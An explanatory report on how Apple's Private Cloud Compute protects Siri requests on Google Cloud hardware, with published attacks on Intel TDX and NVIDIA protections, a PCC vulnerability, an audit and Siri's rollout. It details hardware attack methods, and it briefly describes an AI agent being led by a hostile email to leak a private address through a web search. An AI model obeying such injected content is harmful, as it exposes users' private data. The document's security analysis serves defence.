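In 2024 Apple wrote that the root of trust for PCC was "our compute node", a server built around Apple's own chips. The servers that run AFM 3 Cloud Pro are in Google's data centres and have Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple kept its five requirements when it announced PCC on Google Cloud on 8 June 2026, but because of these differences it had to find new ways to enforce most of them.

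Chip makers and cloud companies already sold many of the parts, but Apple said nobody had combined them into a complete system that could work at global scale. Apple started with Intel's protected virtual machines, NVIDIA's protected GPUs and Google's Titan security chip.

### What the hardware proves

A cloud server normally runs two layers of system software. The host controls the physical machine and includes the hypervisor, a program that creates virtual machines and divides the memory among them. Each virtual machine runs a guest, a separate operating system with the customer's programs. On Google Cloud, Apple's software reads the user's request in a guest, so someone at Google who wanted to see the request might try from the host first.

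Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) create the confidential VM that protects the guest from the host. The processor encrypts the guest's data before writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back, using a key that never leaves the chip.

TDX also lets the processor sign a statement, called a quote, with the fingerprint of the guest's software. One fingerprint has to cover many programs, and the usual method is to build it up as the machine starts. Before each program runs, the machine combines the fingerprint so far with the new program:

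*h*<sub>new</sub> = H(*h*<sub>old</sub>, program)

H is the hash function that computes the fingerprints. Changing the first program changes every later value, and there is no practical way to choose later programs that restore the original final value. A valid quote shows that a genuine Intel processor started a protected virtual machine with exactly this software. The quote doesn't cover the GPU, where the model does most of its arithmetic.

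The GPU's memory holds the model's weights, the user's text in numerical form and the stored data about the conversation. NVIDIA Confidential Computing extends the protected area to include this memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's H100 chip, explains that the virtual machine encrypts the data in its own memory and puts the encrypted copy in a staging area outside that memory. The GPU fetches the copy and decrypts it inside the chip. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU produces its own attestation report and releases the keys for this traffic only after the whole chain of attestations has passed.

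NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which Apple uses, encrypts both the GPU's own memory and the direct links between GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the older H100 left the memory unencrypted and did not protect the links. AFM 3 Cloud Pro probably needs several GPUs at once, and they would exchange partial results about the user's text for every token. On H100s, this traffic would have been exposed unless it took a slower route through the host.

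NVIDIA's protection needs a confidential VM on the processor, so a break in Intel's protection could expose the GPU's data as well. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* also says that NVIDIA has published too little for outsiders to judge how well its design withstands attack.

Google's Titan chip covers an earlier stage, when the machine loads its startup firmware. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) describes Titan as sitting between the flash memory that stores this firmware and the processors that run it. The machine checks the signature on every startup component and cannot join Google's production network if a check fails. Titan blocks versions that Google has revoked, so an attacker can't reinstall old firmware with a known security flaw. It also gives each machine a cryptographic identity.

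These checks help protect against a thief or a careless technician. But Google makes Titan and decides which firmware it accepts, so Titan alone would be poor evidence that Google itself had acted honestly.

### What Apple added

Confidential computing normally requires a customer to check only the guest and the chips, not the host. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes TDX as removing the hypervisor from the trusted computing base. Apple's requirements cover the host as well. Outsiders must be able to inspect the firmware, the host, the guest and the applications, and nobody may have privileged access to any of them.

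Apple did this because a host can get information about a guest without reading its memory. They share parts of the processor, including the cache, a small store of recently used data. A malicious host can fill the cache with its own data, let the guest run, and then time how long that data takes to load. If an item loads slowly, the guest has pushed it out of the cache, which shows roughly which memory addresses the guest used. If the guest looks up each word of a request in a table, those addresses may reveal the words.

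Researchers at Google and two other institutions reported in a paper that a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data from confidential VMs. Intel responded in an April security notice, *TDXRay* (2026), that software inside the VM can prevent this if it follows Intel's guidance on side channels. That guidance is hard to follow in a large AI program, which is a good reason to keep hostile software off the host as well.

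Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that Apple and Google developed an open-source host stack specifically for PCC. In the original PCC, by contrast, researchers have to study most of the software as machine code. Apple also promised to publish all the finished programs for the Google servers. Taken literally, this promise covers NVIDIA's and Intel's firmware too, which would partly answer the complaint about NVIDIA's secrecy. Neither company promised reproducible builds in its announcement, and the original PCC lacked them too.

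Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, because software checks are little help if someone replaces the hardware underneath. Anyone able to check the ledger can detect a changed or missing entry. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* interprets this to mean that Apple tracks every physical component itself instead of relying on Google. But Apple's post does not explain whether an entry stands for a server or for each chip inside it, who inspects the hardware before Apple records it, or whether the public can read the ledger. If someone had tampered with a server before Apple recorded it, its entry would still be valid.

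For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires the software attestation to trace back to roots of trust from at least two independent vendors. Suppose, for illustration, that each vendor has a 1 percent chance per year of losing control of a signing key. Requiring two vendors instead of one would then reduce an attacker's yearly chance of being able to forge an attestation from 1 percent to 0.01 percent (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), if the failures are independent.

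The rule makes it harder to lie about what a server is running, but it does much less to protect the data itself. A request is readable inside both the Intel processor and the NVIDIA GPU, so an attacker who could read one chip's protected memory would not need to read the other's. Using a second vendor therefore adds another chip that could leak. If each chip independently had a 1 percent chance per year of such a flaw, the chance of at least one flaw would be 1 − 0.99², or about 2 percent.

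Apple also designed its software inside the virtual machines on the assumption that attackers would find bugs in it. The code that first reads a request from the network is the easiest to attack, because it has to handle whatever arrives. Apple runs this code in a dedicated process within its own namespace, an operating-system feature that restricts what a process can see. An attacker who took over that process would still have to break out of it to reach the model or anyone else's request.

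The private keys are in a separate confidential VM that takes no outside input. An attacker who broke into the software running the model might see the requests passing through it, but could not steal the keys and decrypt other requests elsewhere. On Apple silicon, these keys are protected by the Secure Enclave, a separate processor, while the separation on Google Cloud presumably depends on TDX.

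Finally, after a short time, Apple recycles the shared software that runs the model, much as it periodically clears memory on its own servers. It has not said how long that time is.

### How an iPhone refuses a server

A request for AFM 3 Cloud Pro should begin like any other PCC request, with anonymous credentials and a relay run by another company. When the phone examines the servers that might answer the request, the evidence about an Apple silicon node leads back to its Secure Enclave and a certificate from Apple, while the evidence about a Google Cloud node has to come from Intel's, NVIDIA's and Google's hardware.

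The basic test is the same. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) writes such a test as a formula, shown here with the log as *L*:

*A*(*B*) = VerifyAttestation(*m*(*B*)) ∧ *m*(*B*) ∈ *L*

*B* is the software on the server and *m*(*B*) is its fingerprint. The phone accepts the server only if the attestation is valid and (∧) the fingerprint is in the public log. Apple must also have signed the software.

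Suppose an engineer at Google adds a line to the host software that saves users' requests, and starts the altered version on one server:

1. The hardware computes the fingerprint of the altered software, which differs from the approved one.
2. The hardware signs it. The signature is genuine, so the first half of the test succeeds.
3. The phone looks for the fingerprint in the log and does not find it, so the second half fails.
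4. The phone does not encrypt the request's key to that server, which therefore has no means of decrypting the request.

The engineer might instead make the server present an attestation copied from an honest machine. Both halves of the test would then succeed. But the phone would encrypt the request to the honest machine's public key, and the altered server doesn't have the matching private key.

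Google owns the server, so it can still run the altered software, but that server won't receive any requests. If Google did this to every server, Siri would lose its most capable model, but nobody's messages would leak.

When a server passes the test, the phone sends the encrypted package. The isolated process reads it first, and the separate key VM presumably unlocks it. The text then goes to the guest that runs the model, and from there through the encrypted staging area to the GPU. If the protections work, the user's words are readable only inside the Intel and NVIDIA chips. Apple has not published the exact sequence.

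Apple also doesn't say whether the phone checks the signatures that lead back to the other vendors, or whether an Apple service checks them and passes on the result, in which case users would have to trust that service too. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, describe another Google product, Confidential Space, for which Intel now offers a checking service independent of Google. They don't mention PCC using it.

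Even a perfect check shows only which program is running. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), an industry group's conference report, includes a warning from Raghu Yeluri of Intel that an AI agent can run exactly the right code and still be corrupted by what it reads. This is a particular concern for AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which handles the tasks that use tools. If a hostile email caused the model to put a private address into a web search, the server would still pass every check.

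### The two forms of PCC compared

| | PCC on Apple silicon | PCC on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The node deletes the request after replying, and each restart destroys the disk key | The same requirement; Apple recycles the shared model software after a short time but has not described how it treats the disk |
| Enforceable guarantees | The Secure Enclave holds the keys, and the node runs only code that Apple has signed | A separate confidential VM holds the keys, Intel and NVIDIA chips encrypt data in use, and phones refuse software that Apple has not signed |
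| No privileged runtime access | No remote shell and no debugging tools | The same rule for the guest, the host and the firmware |
| Non-targetability | Anonymous credentials, an outside relay, few nodes per request, and sealed and inspected servers | The same requirement, plus a hardware ledger; Apple has not described how it selects nodes |
| Verifiable transparency | A public log, the finished programs, some source code, and tools for running the node software on a Mac | An open-source host stack, with the finished programs, research tools and access to live nodes in research mode promised |
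| Who makes the hardware | Apple | Intel (processor), NVIDIA (GPUs) and Google (Titan chip) |
| Who has physical access | Apple's data-centre staff | Google's data-centre staff |

The most important difference is in the last row. Apple did not say in its June post whether Google's servers go through the same imaging, sealing and outside observation as Apple's own servers. The latest audit of PCC's provisioning that Apple listed in July covers a period ending on 30 April 2026, before Apple announced the expansion.

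An M2 Ultra's memory chips are in the same package as its processor, whereas Intel servers usually use plug-in memory modules. Plug-in modules make it much easier to fit a device between the memory and the processor and monitor the data passing between them.

### Who might still get at a request

A dishonest administrator at Google would probably start by trying to log in to the host or copy its memory. The host should offer no way to log in, and adding one would change its fingerprint. The copied memory would be encrypted. The administrator might then try to access the machine physically.

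Google Cloud's list of threats includes insiders who freeze a memory module to preserve its contents and take it away, or who plug hostile hardware into a server. TDX's encryption should make the frozen module useless. A device that stays in place while the server runs is harder to defend against. In 2024, Google wrote that its custom motherboards leave out debugging ports and help it detect when someone connects or disconnects hardware, but it was describing its infrastructure in general. Neither Apple nor Google has said who may approach the PCC servers or who supervises those people.

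If hackers exploit a bug in the approved host software after it has started, the startup fingerprint stays the same and phones continue to accept the server. Apple then depends on TDX and NVIDIA's encryption, which it said it would not rely on alone. These should keep the intruder out of the guest's memory, but a side-channel attack might succeed. Attestation keeps altered software from receiving requests, while encryption limits the damage if hackers later break into approved software.

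An attacker who swaps a component that has an identity risks detection. NVIDIA's attestation should expose a counterfeit GPU, and the ledger should expose a server that does not belong to the fleet. An extra part is much harder to detect. A small device between the processor and a memory module has no identity and runs no software that the server would measure, so every attestation remains valid. Only physical inspection is likely to find it, and Apple has not described how anyone inspects the servers once they are in use.

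An attacker with a stolen Intel signing key could make an ordinary computer look like a protected Intel server. The two-vendor rule should prevent this, because hardware from at least one other vendor would also have to attest to the machine. But Apple has not said which vendors it pairs for which component. If Titan is one of the two, Google already controls it and would need to defeat only the other vendor's hardware. Both vendors' protections may also fail together. Someone with a server on a workbench can attack its Intel and NVIDIA chips together, in which case multiplying the probabilities of each being compromised greatly understates the risk.

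InfoQ quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asked what would happen if Google had to comply with a government request that Apple would have fought. The answer depends largely on what the government orders. A demand for last month's requests should produce nothing, because PCC does not keep them. Software that tapped the host would change the host's fingerprint, so phones would not send it requests. But a government might order Google to let its technicians secretly attach equipment to the machines. The main obstacle would be the encryption in Intel's and NVIDIA's chips. Non-targetability would prevent the technicians from choosing whose requests they received, though they could search for a name in the requests that arrived.

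InfoQ notes that the companies have not disclosed which Google Cloud regions PCC uses, so users cannot tell which governments have jurisdiction over the data centres. The vendors are less independent legally than commercially, because Apple, Google, Intel and NVIDIA all have their headquarters in California and the US government could in principle send orders to all four. At the June summit, Mark Russinovich of Microsoft described a cloud in which even a "compelled provider" could not extract customers' data. He presented it as the last stage of a long development, and Microsoft still regards it as a goal.

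The public log is still the main check on Apple's control of the server software, and nothing new stops Apple from changing the software on the phone. Google's servers may protect users from Apple better than Apple's own do in one respect. Apple could certify a false node on its own servers without another company's help, but on Google Cloud it would need false attestations from other companies' hardware, provided phones check those attestations themselves.

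### Krstić's four levels

Ivan Krstić, Apple's vice president of security engineering and architecture, explained the system at the Confidential Computing Summit in San Francisco, about two weeks after the announcement. He introduced a scale for judging cloud AI services. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) describes the scale in the most detail.

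| Level | What the service offers |
|---|---|
| 0 | Traditional cloud AI, where privacy rests largely on the provider's policies |
| 1 | A sealed environment that outsiders can audit, with a record of the software loaded at startup and logs that resist tampering |
| 2 | Verifiable transparency, anonymous authentication and non-targetability |
| 3, "Frontier Security and Privacy" | Defences against sophisticated side-channel attacks and tampering in the hardware supply chain, with as little trust as possible in the cloud provider |

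According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, Krstić argued that most systems in production reach at most Level 1 of the scale. Buying confidential VMs is not enough, because a service at Level 1 can prove which software it runs, but its operator may still know who sent each request and can direct a chosen person's requests to a compromised server. Krstić therefore treated non-targetability as non-negotiable. Non-targetability also makes leaked data harder to connect to a person.

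The ledger, the two-vendor rule and the inspection of the host are all Level 3 measures. Krstić said Apple had refused to lower its requirements when it moved to Google's cloud. But Apple wrote the scale, and its top level closely matches what Apple had just built. A service could also have all the defences on the list without anyone having measured how well they work. In June, Apple was still introducing some of the protections on Google Cloud.

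### Whether the guarantee is weaker

The best argument that nothing has changed for users is that Apple's 2024 design already accounted for skilled attackers with physical access to a server, and limited what they could gain. A Google technician with laboratory equipment would be such an attacker. The phone still makes the final decision about whether to trust a server, using the same public log and Apple's signature.

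The Google Cloud version of PCC also adds confidential computing, which the original lacked. Edera, a security vendor, describes the original as processing unencrypted data inside a node that the user has to trust, whereas confidential computing assumes the surrounding infrastructure is untrustworthy. Apple's new design uses both approaches, checking the host and then encrypting the guest's memory in case the check was not enough.

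ABI Research, an analyst firm, by contrast calls the move a compromise in Apple's core privacy strategy. It overstates part of its case, because phones still encrypt each request to the servers they have checked, models on the device work as before, and memory encryption is designed to defeat some of the attacks the firm lists, such as removing the memory chips. Its objection that Apple has given up control of the full stack is harder to dismiss. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* similarly notes that the independent roots of trust add vendors, firmware, attestation systems and supply chains that users have to trust.

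Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog whose author believes in confidential computing and praises the original PCC, writes that the technology's record of vulnerabilities "grows every year". Some of these vulnerabilities come from a deliberate choice by chip makers. Intel's early version for personal computers protected a small area of memory, even against someone who tampered with the memory chips. The server versions, including TDX, protect far more memory but resist physical tampering less well. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that discusses this trade-off, describes cloud confidential computing as essentially a joint product of the hardware vendor and the cloud operator. The chip maker supplies the encryption and relies on the operator to guard the machines.

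This division of labour is sensible for most customers, who worry more about hackers than about Google. Apple's users are in a different position because Apple promised to keep Google out. PCC on Google Cloud looks about as strong as the original against software attacks, but it is probably weaker against someone who can open the server, because Google's staff guard the machines and Apple has not shown that it inspects them as thoroughly as its own.

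A physical attack on one server might also expose more people, because NVIDIA's servers are much faster than Apple's and PCC needs fewer of them for the same work. Apple has not published how many of each it would need, but if 500 NVIDIA servers could replace 10,000 of Apple's, one compromised server would handle 1 request in 500 instead of 1 in 10,000. Those would be the complex requests for which Siri is likely to send the most personal material.

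## June to December 2026: what audits, bugs and published attacks show

When people began testing the new Siri in June 2026, PCC on Google Cloud was unfinished. Apple had said it would add the protections gradually over the summer, but had not said which ones were missing at the start. Phones would accept only software Apple had approved. Beyond that, testers could not tell how well the servers in Google's data centres protected them.

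Apple released the finished Siri AI on 14 September, but it does not appear to have announced by early December that the full set of protections was in place. The work may well be complete, but the only public evidence is a plan from June.

### What Apple had delivered by December

Apple also promised in June to let outsiders examine the Google servers as closely as its own.

| What Apple promised in June | What was public by early December |
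|---|---|
| More technical detail at the Confidential Computing Summit | Krstić's talk in late June |
| All the finished programs that run on the servers | No sign of them |
| Public research tools for the new servers | No sign of them |
| Live nodes in research mode, through the bounty programme | No sign of them |
| Details of the research programme | No sign of them |
| An updated Security Guide | New chapters on other features, none named for Google Cloud |

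Apple said only that the guide and the research programme would come "later this year", so neither is late until the end of December. InfoQ (2026) still listed both as plans in July. Researchers download programs through the transparency log, so Apple may also have released some there without announcing them.

If Apple's 90-day limit from 2024 applies to Google's servers, the programs have a stricter deadline. Software logged for the first testers on 8 June would have been due by 6 September, and software logged on the day of Siri AI's release would be due by 13 December. Apple did not repeat the commitment when it announced PCC on Google Cloud.

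The Security Guide changed over the summer. The contents list that ConductAtlas captured on 7 July includes chapters on analysing home-security video, on an agent that coordinates tools across several nodes, and on a "Multi-Turn Agent". The last of these keeps a connection open during a conversation "with bounded cross-request state", so some data from one question stays available for the next, within limits. Conversations need this, but it means researchers have to establish when the node deletes the data as well as whether it does.

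The chapter on the root of trust still refers to custom-built server hardware, which fits Apple's servers better than Google's. ConductAtlas later recorded no change to the guide's front page between 14 August and 21 October, but Apple could have added material on Google Cloud to existing chapters.

Researchers can't easily make up for the missing tools. The existing Virtual Research Environment is for software that runs on Apple chips. Researchers also couldn't rent a machine like those at Google, going by Google Cloud's release notes up to 26 June, which list TDX only with NVIDIA's older H100, and a Blackwell GPU only with an AMD processor. Outsiders could therefore test the parts of Apple's design separately, but not in the combination that Apple uses.

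### A flaw in the program that sets up PCC nodes

PCC on Apple silicon has been open to inspection since 2024. Drinor Selmanaj, the founder and chief technology officer of Sentry, found a serious flaw in it. Apple paid him $150,000, according to *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026).

The flaw, CVE-2026-20685, was in `darwin-init`, the program that fetches a node's configuration and installs its software at start-up. Sentry explains that the program unpacked downloaded archives without checking where their files would go. A malicious archive could put files outside the intended folder, and the program wrote them with full administrator rights. Selmanaj used this to redirect the node's telemetry (measurements of its own work) to a server he controlled.

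An attacker needed "a privileged network position", according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record. GCVE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) specifies access to the same or an adjacent network, and rates the flaw's severity 6.5 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality. The flaw could therefore be exploited directly only by someone already in or next to the data centre's network who could interfere with what a node received while starting.

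The published descriptions suggest that the exposed data was information about requests more than the requests themselves. Selmanaj describes it as telemetry, and Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, describes it as data linked to AI requests. MITRE's record mentions only "sensitive information". These descriptions don't establish that the text of anyone's question or email leaked. PCC's log filter should have kept such text out of the telemetry, but it is unclear whether someone able to write files with full rights could also have weakened the filter.

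The reward equals the maximum in Apple's 2024 list for accessing request data from a privileged position in the network, which suggests that Apple took the risk to users seriously. But Apple also considers the quality of a report and its proof, so the amount doesn't show what an attacker could have read. Selmanaj found the flaw in a test copy of the software. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) reproduces an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists no known exploitation.

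Apple fixed the flaw in PCC release 5E290.3 and disclosed it on 18 May 2026, three weeks before it announced PCC on Google Cloud. The flaw affected PCC on Apple silicon. The servers at Google also need a set-up program, but outsiders do not yet have the tools to examine it in the same way.

The case supports Apple's decision to open PCC to researchers. Selmanaj found a real problem without access to Apple's data centres, using the research environment and published source code. In an ordinary cloud service, an outsider would probably never have seen the faulty program.

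A vulnerable node would still have passed every phone's check, because it was running the software that Apple had approved. The published source code included a function for validating this part of the configuration, but the function was empty. MITRE's record lists every release before the fix as affected. Such records often include all earlier versions by default, but if this one is accurate, the flaw may have been open to inspection for as long as 19 months before Apple fixed it.

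Publishing software therefore helps only if skilled people examine it and Apple deals with their reports. In August Apple limited how many bounty reports a researcher could have open, after unchecked findings from AI tools flooded its queue. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) describes concern that credible reports would now be delayed.

Apple's limits on tokens restrict testing of the live service. Dittmar and colleagues could get one-time tokens for about 1,000 requests from one long-lived token before Apple blocked the long-lived token until the next day. As few as 400 consecutive requests in a day could disable it for one to two months. The researchers therefore had to collect tokens from many devices.

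### How a device on the memory can defeat encryption

In October 2025, eight months before Apple announced PCC on Google Cloud, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the hardware protection that PCC now uses there. The name comes from "trusted execution environment", the general term for a protected area such as a confidential VM. The attacker fits an interposer, a small device that records data, between a memory module and its slot. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

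Because of TDX, the interposer records only ciphertext, the encrypted form of the data. But the encryption is deterministic, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains. In simplified form:

*C* = E<sub>K</sub>(*a*, *D*)

The ciphertext depends only on the secret key, the memory address and the data. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, it produces the same ciphertext both times. An eavesdropper can't decrypt the ciphertext but can recognise the repetition.

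Such repetitions can reveal a secret. For example, a program might process a 256-bit signing key one bit at a time, writing one of two values to the same address for each bit. The interposer would record 256 ciphertexts of only two kinds. The attacker wouldn't know which kind meant 0, but would have only two possible keys to try, and a test signature would show which was right. Carefully written programs avoid such an obvious pattern, so a real attack takes more work.

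Intel's earlier version for personal computers avoided the problem by including a value that changed with every write. Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Fixing the server version would require a new encryption engine inside the processor, and *TEE Anchor* calls it unrealistic to wait for one as of 2026.

TEE.fail's most important target was the key that certifies an Intel processor's attestations. The security firm CENSUS, which tested TDX with H100 GPUs on Google Cloud in April 2025, wrote in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) that only Intel could access the private half of this key. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail can extract it completely.

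The researchers used stolen keys to forge a TDX attestation containing nonsensical fingerprints. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the forged attestation passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate", and that the attack took about 15 minutes. The stolen keys also undermined NVIDIA's protection. SecurityWeek explains that an attacker could then run AI work without any hardware protection, which attestation is supposed to rule out.

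Intel (2025) lists the 4th and 5th generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6 as affected. Apple has not named the processor it uses, but according to the forum post, every TDX-capable processor since the 4th generation is affected. Intel says its technology is not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind.

Two related attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, are less relevant to PCC. Intel says both affect only its 3rd generation of Xeon processors with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap reads encrypted memory traffic, as TEE.fail does. Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that should lead elsewhere.

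### Attacks through software and firmware

Someone who controls the host software can attack a confidential virtual machine (VM) without physical access to the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites two such attacks on TDX, TDXdown and TDXploit. Both use single-stepping, in which the host interrupts the VM after each instruction and observes its effects on shared parts of the processor. If a program runs different instructions depending on whether a bit of a secret key is 0 or 1, the host can learn the key one bit at a time.

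On 10 February 2026, Google Cloud announced that a vulnerability in TDX's own firmware "was discovered and is being addressed" (bulletin GCP-2026-008). As of 26 June, its release notes had no later entry on the flaw, although an April entry described a similar problem in AMD's technology as already fixed. Google did not state in the notes whether the February flaw affected the machines it was preparing for Apple.

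CENSUS found in its test that attestation generally worked as intended, but that outsiders could not verify some of the firmware it depended on. CENSUS could reproduce the fingerprint of the virtual machine's startup firmware with a Google tool, but did not have access to all of the source code. Apple has promised to publish all the programs, which would help if they include this firmware.

*Insecure Until Proven Updated* demonstrates an even more serious failure in an older AMD server processor, where software alone can extract a secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. The attack doesn't apply to PCC on Google Cloud, which uses Intel processors, but the paper makes a good case for requiring a second vendor.

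### Which of Apple's protections would help

No published work shows any of these attacks succeeding against PCC on Google Cloud. The table compares them with the protections Apple described in June.

| Attack | Access and cost | What would help | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, used to forge an attestation | An Intel server that the attacker can open; under $1,000 for the device | The hardware ledger and the two-vendor rule | Checking that the firmware is up to date |
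| TEE.fail, used to spy on a working PCC server | Entry to Google's data centre; under $1,000 for the device | Non-targetability, which limits whom the attacker can spy on | Attestation, the ledger and the two-vendor rule |
| WireTap and Battering RAM | Physical access to an older server; cheap equipment | The use of newer processors | Attestation, if the attacker could reach such a server |
| TDXdown and TDXploit | Control of the host software; no special equipment | Attestation of the host and the ban on privileged access | Both, if the attacker exploits a bug in approved host software |
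| A flaw in TDX firmware | Depends on the flaw | Publishing the firmware and refusing old versions | Attestation, until there is a fix |

An attacker could forge an attestation without entering Google's data centre by buying a suitable Intel server, extracting its key and using the key to present an ordinary computer as a PCC node. The ledger should defeat this attack, because the key is specific to a processor that is not in Apple's fleet. The defence works only if the ledger identifies individual processors and something checks it before a phone sends a request, and Apple has confirmed neither.

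The two-vendor rule would also make an attack harder. But TEE.fail showed that a stolen Intel key can undermine NVIDIA's protection too, so Intel and NVIDIA chips are not fully independent checks. Google's Titan would be a better second check, except against an attacker inside Google.

Spying on a working PCC server is harder to arrange but also harder to stop, because the server's attestation remains valid with an interposer in place. The separate confidential VM that holds the node's private keys uses the same kind of memory module, so isolating it from the network would not hide its memory traffic. Recycling the model software would not help either, because the interposer could record the ciphertext before the data disappeared.

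The attacker would still have to turn encrypted traffic into useful secrets, and an interposer on the processor's memory would not capture data inside the GPU's own memory. Installing the interposer means removing a memory module, which normally requires switching the server off. Inspecting every server after an unexplained shutdown would have a good chance of revealing the device, but neither company has said whether anyone does this.

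TEE.fail therefore makes physical security at Google more important than Apple's description of the system suggests. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for machines in addition to the chip makers' attestations. Apple's ledger does something similar, but an entry can't show whether anyone has opened the server since.

### What the audit covers

Apple hired an outside auditor, EY, to examine how it admits its own servers to PCC. EY's SOC 3 report is a public summary that follows standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. On 25 June, EY (2026) concluded that from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026 Apple's controls were effective and provided reasonable assurance that Apple met its commitments.

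The audit covers the provisioning system, which checks new hardware and issues each node's certificate. Staff from three separate Apple teams must take part in every session where certificates are issued, and one session can include thousands of nodes. Software runs most of the process so that every session follows the same steps. A node must pass five checks before it gets a certificate.

Critics objected in 2024 that Apple could secretly certify a key for a false node. One control addresses this by using Apple's tools to check that the offline machines holding its signing keys have not issued certificates outside these sessions. An audit of such controls is better evidence than Apple's word alone, but it is not proof, because the auditor examines records and procedures over a period, and a company determined to deceive its auditor might succeed.

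The audit applies the criteria for security, processing integrity and confidentiality, but not the separate criteria for privacy. It also excludes users' devices and requests that go to ChatGPT. According to Apple's page on the reports, the auditor gives no assurance about Apple's AI services.

A favourable opinion also does not mean that the node software was free of bugs. Apple disclosed the `darwin-init` flaw less than three weeks after the audited year ended, so nodes very probably ran the faulty program during that year. The two findings are compatible because a company can follow its procedures for approving servers even if the approved software contains a mistake.

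According to the report, PCC on Apple silicon also uses shared facilities outside Apple's own data centres, where Apple relies on Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC for physical security. EY did not test those companies' controls, but Apple reviews their audit reports once a year. It isn't clear whether these buildings contain PCC nodes or only supporting equipment, but Apple already relied on other companies for some physical protection before Google became involved.

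The audit does not cover PCC on Google Cloud. The audit period ended before Apple began using Google's servers, and one requirement was that each node be genuine, untampered Apple silicon, which Google's servers cannot meet. Apple issues a new report every quarter, each covering the previous 12 months. The report for the year to 31 July 2026 would be the first to overlap with the use of Google's servers, but it could cover them only if Apple had widened the scope and set new requirements for Intel and NVIDIA hardware.

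## September to December 2026: which Siri requests the guarantees cover

PCC protects a request only while a PCC node is handling it. Siri AI answers some requests on the device, and for others it searches the web or passes text to another company's app. How much of Apple's promise applies depends on what the user asks. Many people can't use Siri AI because Apple has not released it everywhere.

### Who can use Siri AI

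Siri AI arrived with iOS 27 on 14 September for devices that support Apple Intelligence. According to BGR's *iOS 27 Release Date*, Apple still called it a beta and gave no date for a final version. *Apple Intelligence in appleOS 27*, a collection of reactions to the June announcement, notes that the standard iPhone 17 lacks the memory for Apple's more advanced on-device model. Such phones have only the smaller model, so they may send more requests to servers.

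At launch, Siri AI worked only in English. 9to5Mac's *Apple confirms Siri AI launches in English this month* reports that Apple planned to add French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in October. The list did not include German or Italian, although Apple Intelligence as a whole supports both.

In the EU, Apple offers Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro headset but not on iPhones or iPads. The Apple Watch also lacks it there, because the watch needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest platforms to open functions of their operating systems to competitors. Apple argued that the law would force it to let any assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps without essential safeguards. It had proposed launching Siri AI first, then phasing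 in an intermediary over 18 months. Apple said this intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, would let other assistants safely use the same functions as Siri AI.

The European Commission refused Apple's proposal. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted by Il Sole 24 Ore, called the decision not to launch "Apple's and Apple's alone" and said the company had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. Apple and the Commission seem to be describing the same proposal, which would have given Siri AI a head start of up to 18 months over its competitors.

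A month later, on 16 July, the European Commission decided a similar question for Android, namely how Google must open the system to other companies' AI services (*Alphabet specification proceedings*). Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) explains that Google may run a certification scheme for five restricted features, and that the April draft was stricter. Since the Commission accepts some vetting of assistants, Apple's account of "nearly unlimited access" looks exaggerated. However, Apple wrote it in June, before the Commission published the more flexible version.

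In October, the Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman thought the delay in Europe would last about five months at best (van Genabith, 2026, *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*). Van Genabith thinks Apple is using the delay to pressure Brussels. Apple's stated reasons concern what other assistants could do on a phone, and it did not cite PCC or Google's servers as an obstacle. European Mac users presumably already send requests to both forms of PCC.

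Apple has said much less about China. PhoneArena's *Apple says Siri AI will be delayed in the European Union* reports Federighi's explanation that Apple was still working through regulatory requirements there. All of Apple Intelligence is unavailable in China, so the obstacle is not specific to Siri AI.

### How Siri decides where to run a request

The Next Web's *Apple rebuilt Siri on Google’s AI and Nvidia’s chips* describes a three-tier architecture that runs from the device to Google Cloud. Apple has described the tiers but has not published a full rule for which tier handles a given request.

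In its privacy terms for Apple Intelligence, dated 14 September 2026, Apple writes that its models run entirely on the device "in many cases" and that a task needing more computing power "may" go to PCC. In Apple's two examples, a model on the device identifies priority notifications, while a description typed into Image Playground goes to a server. Apple does not mention Google Cloud in the terms. A user would have to read something like the June security post to learn that Apple sends some requests there, namely complex reasoning and tasks that use tools.

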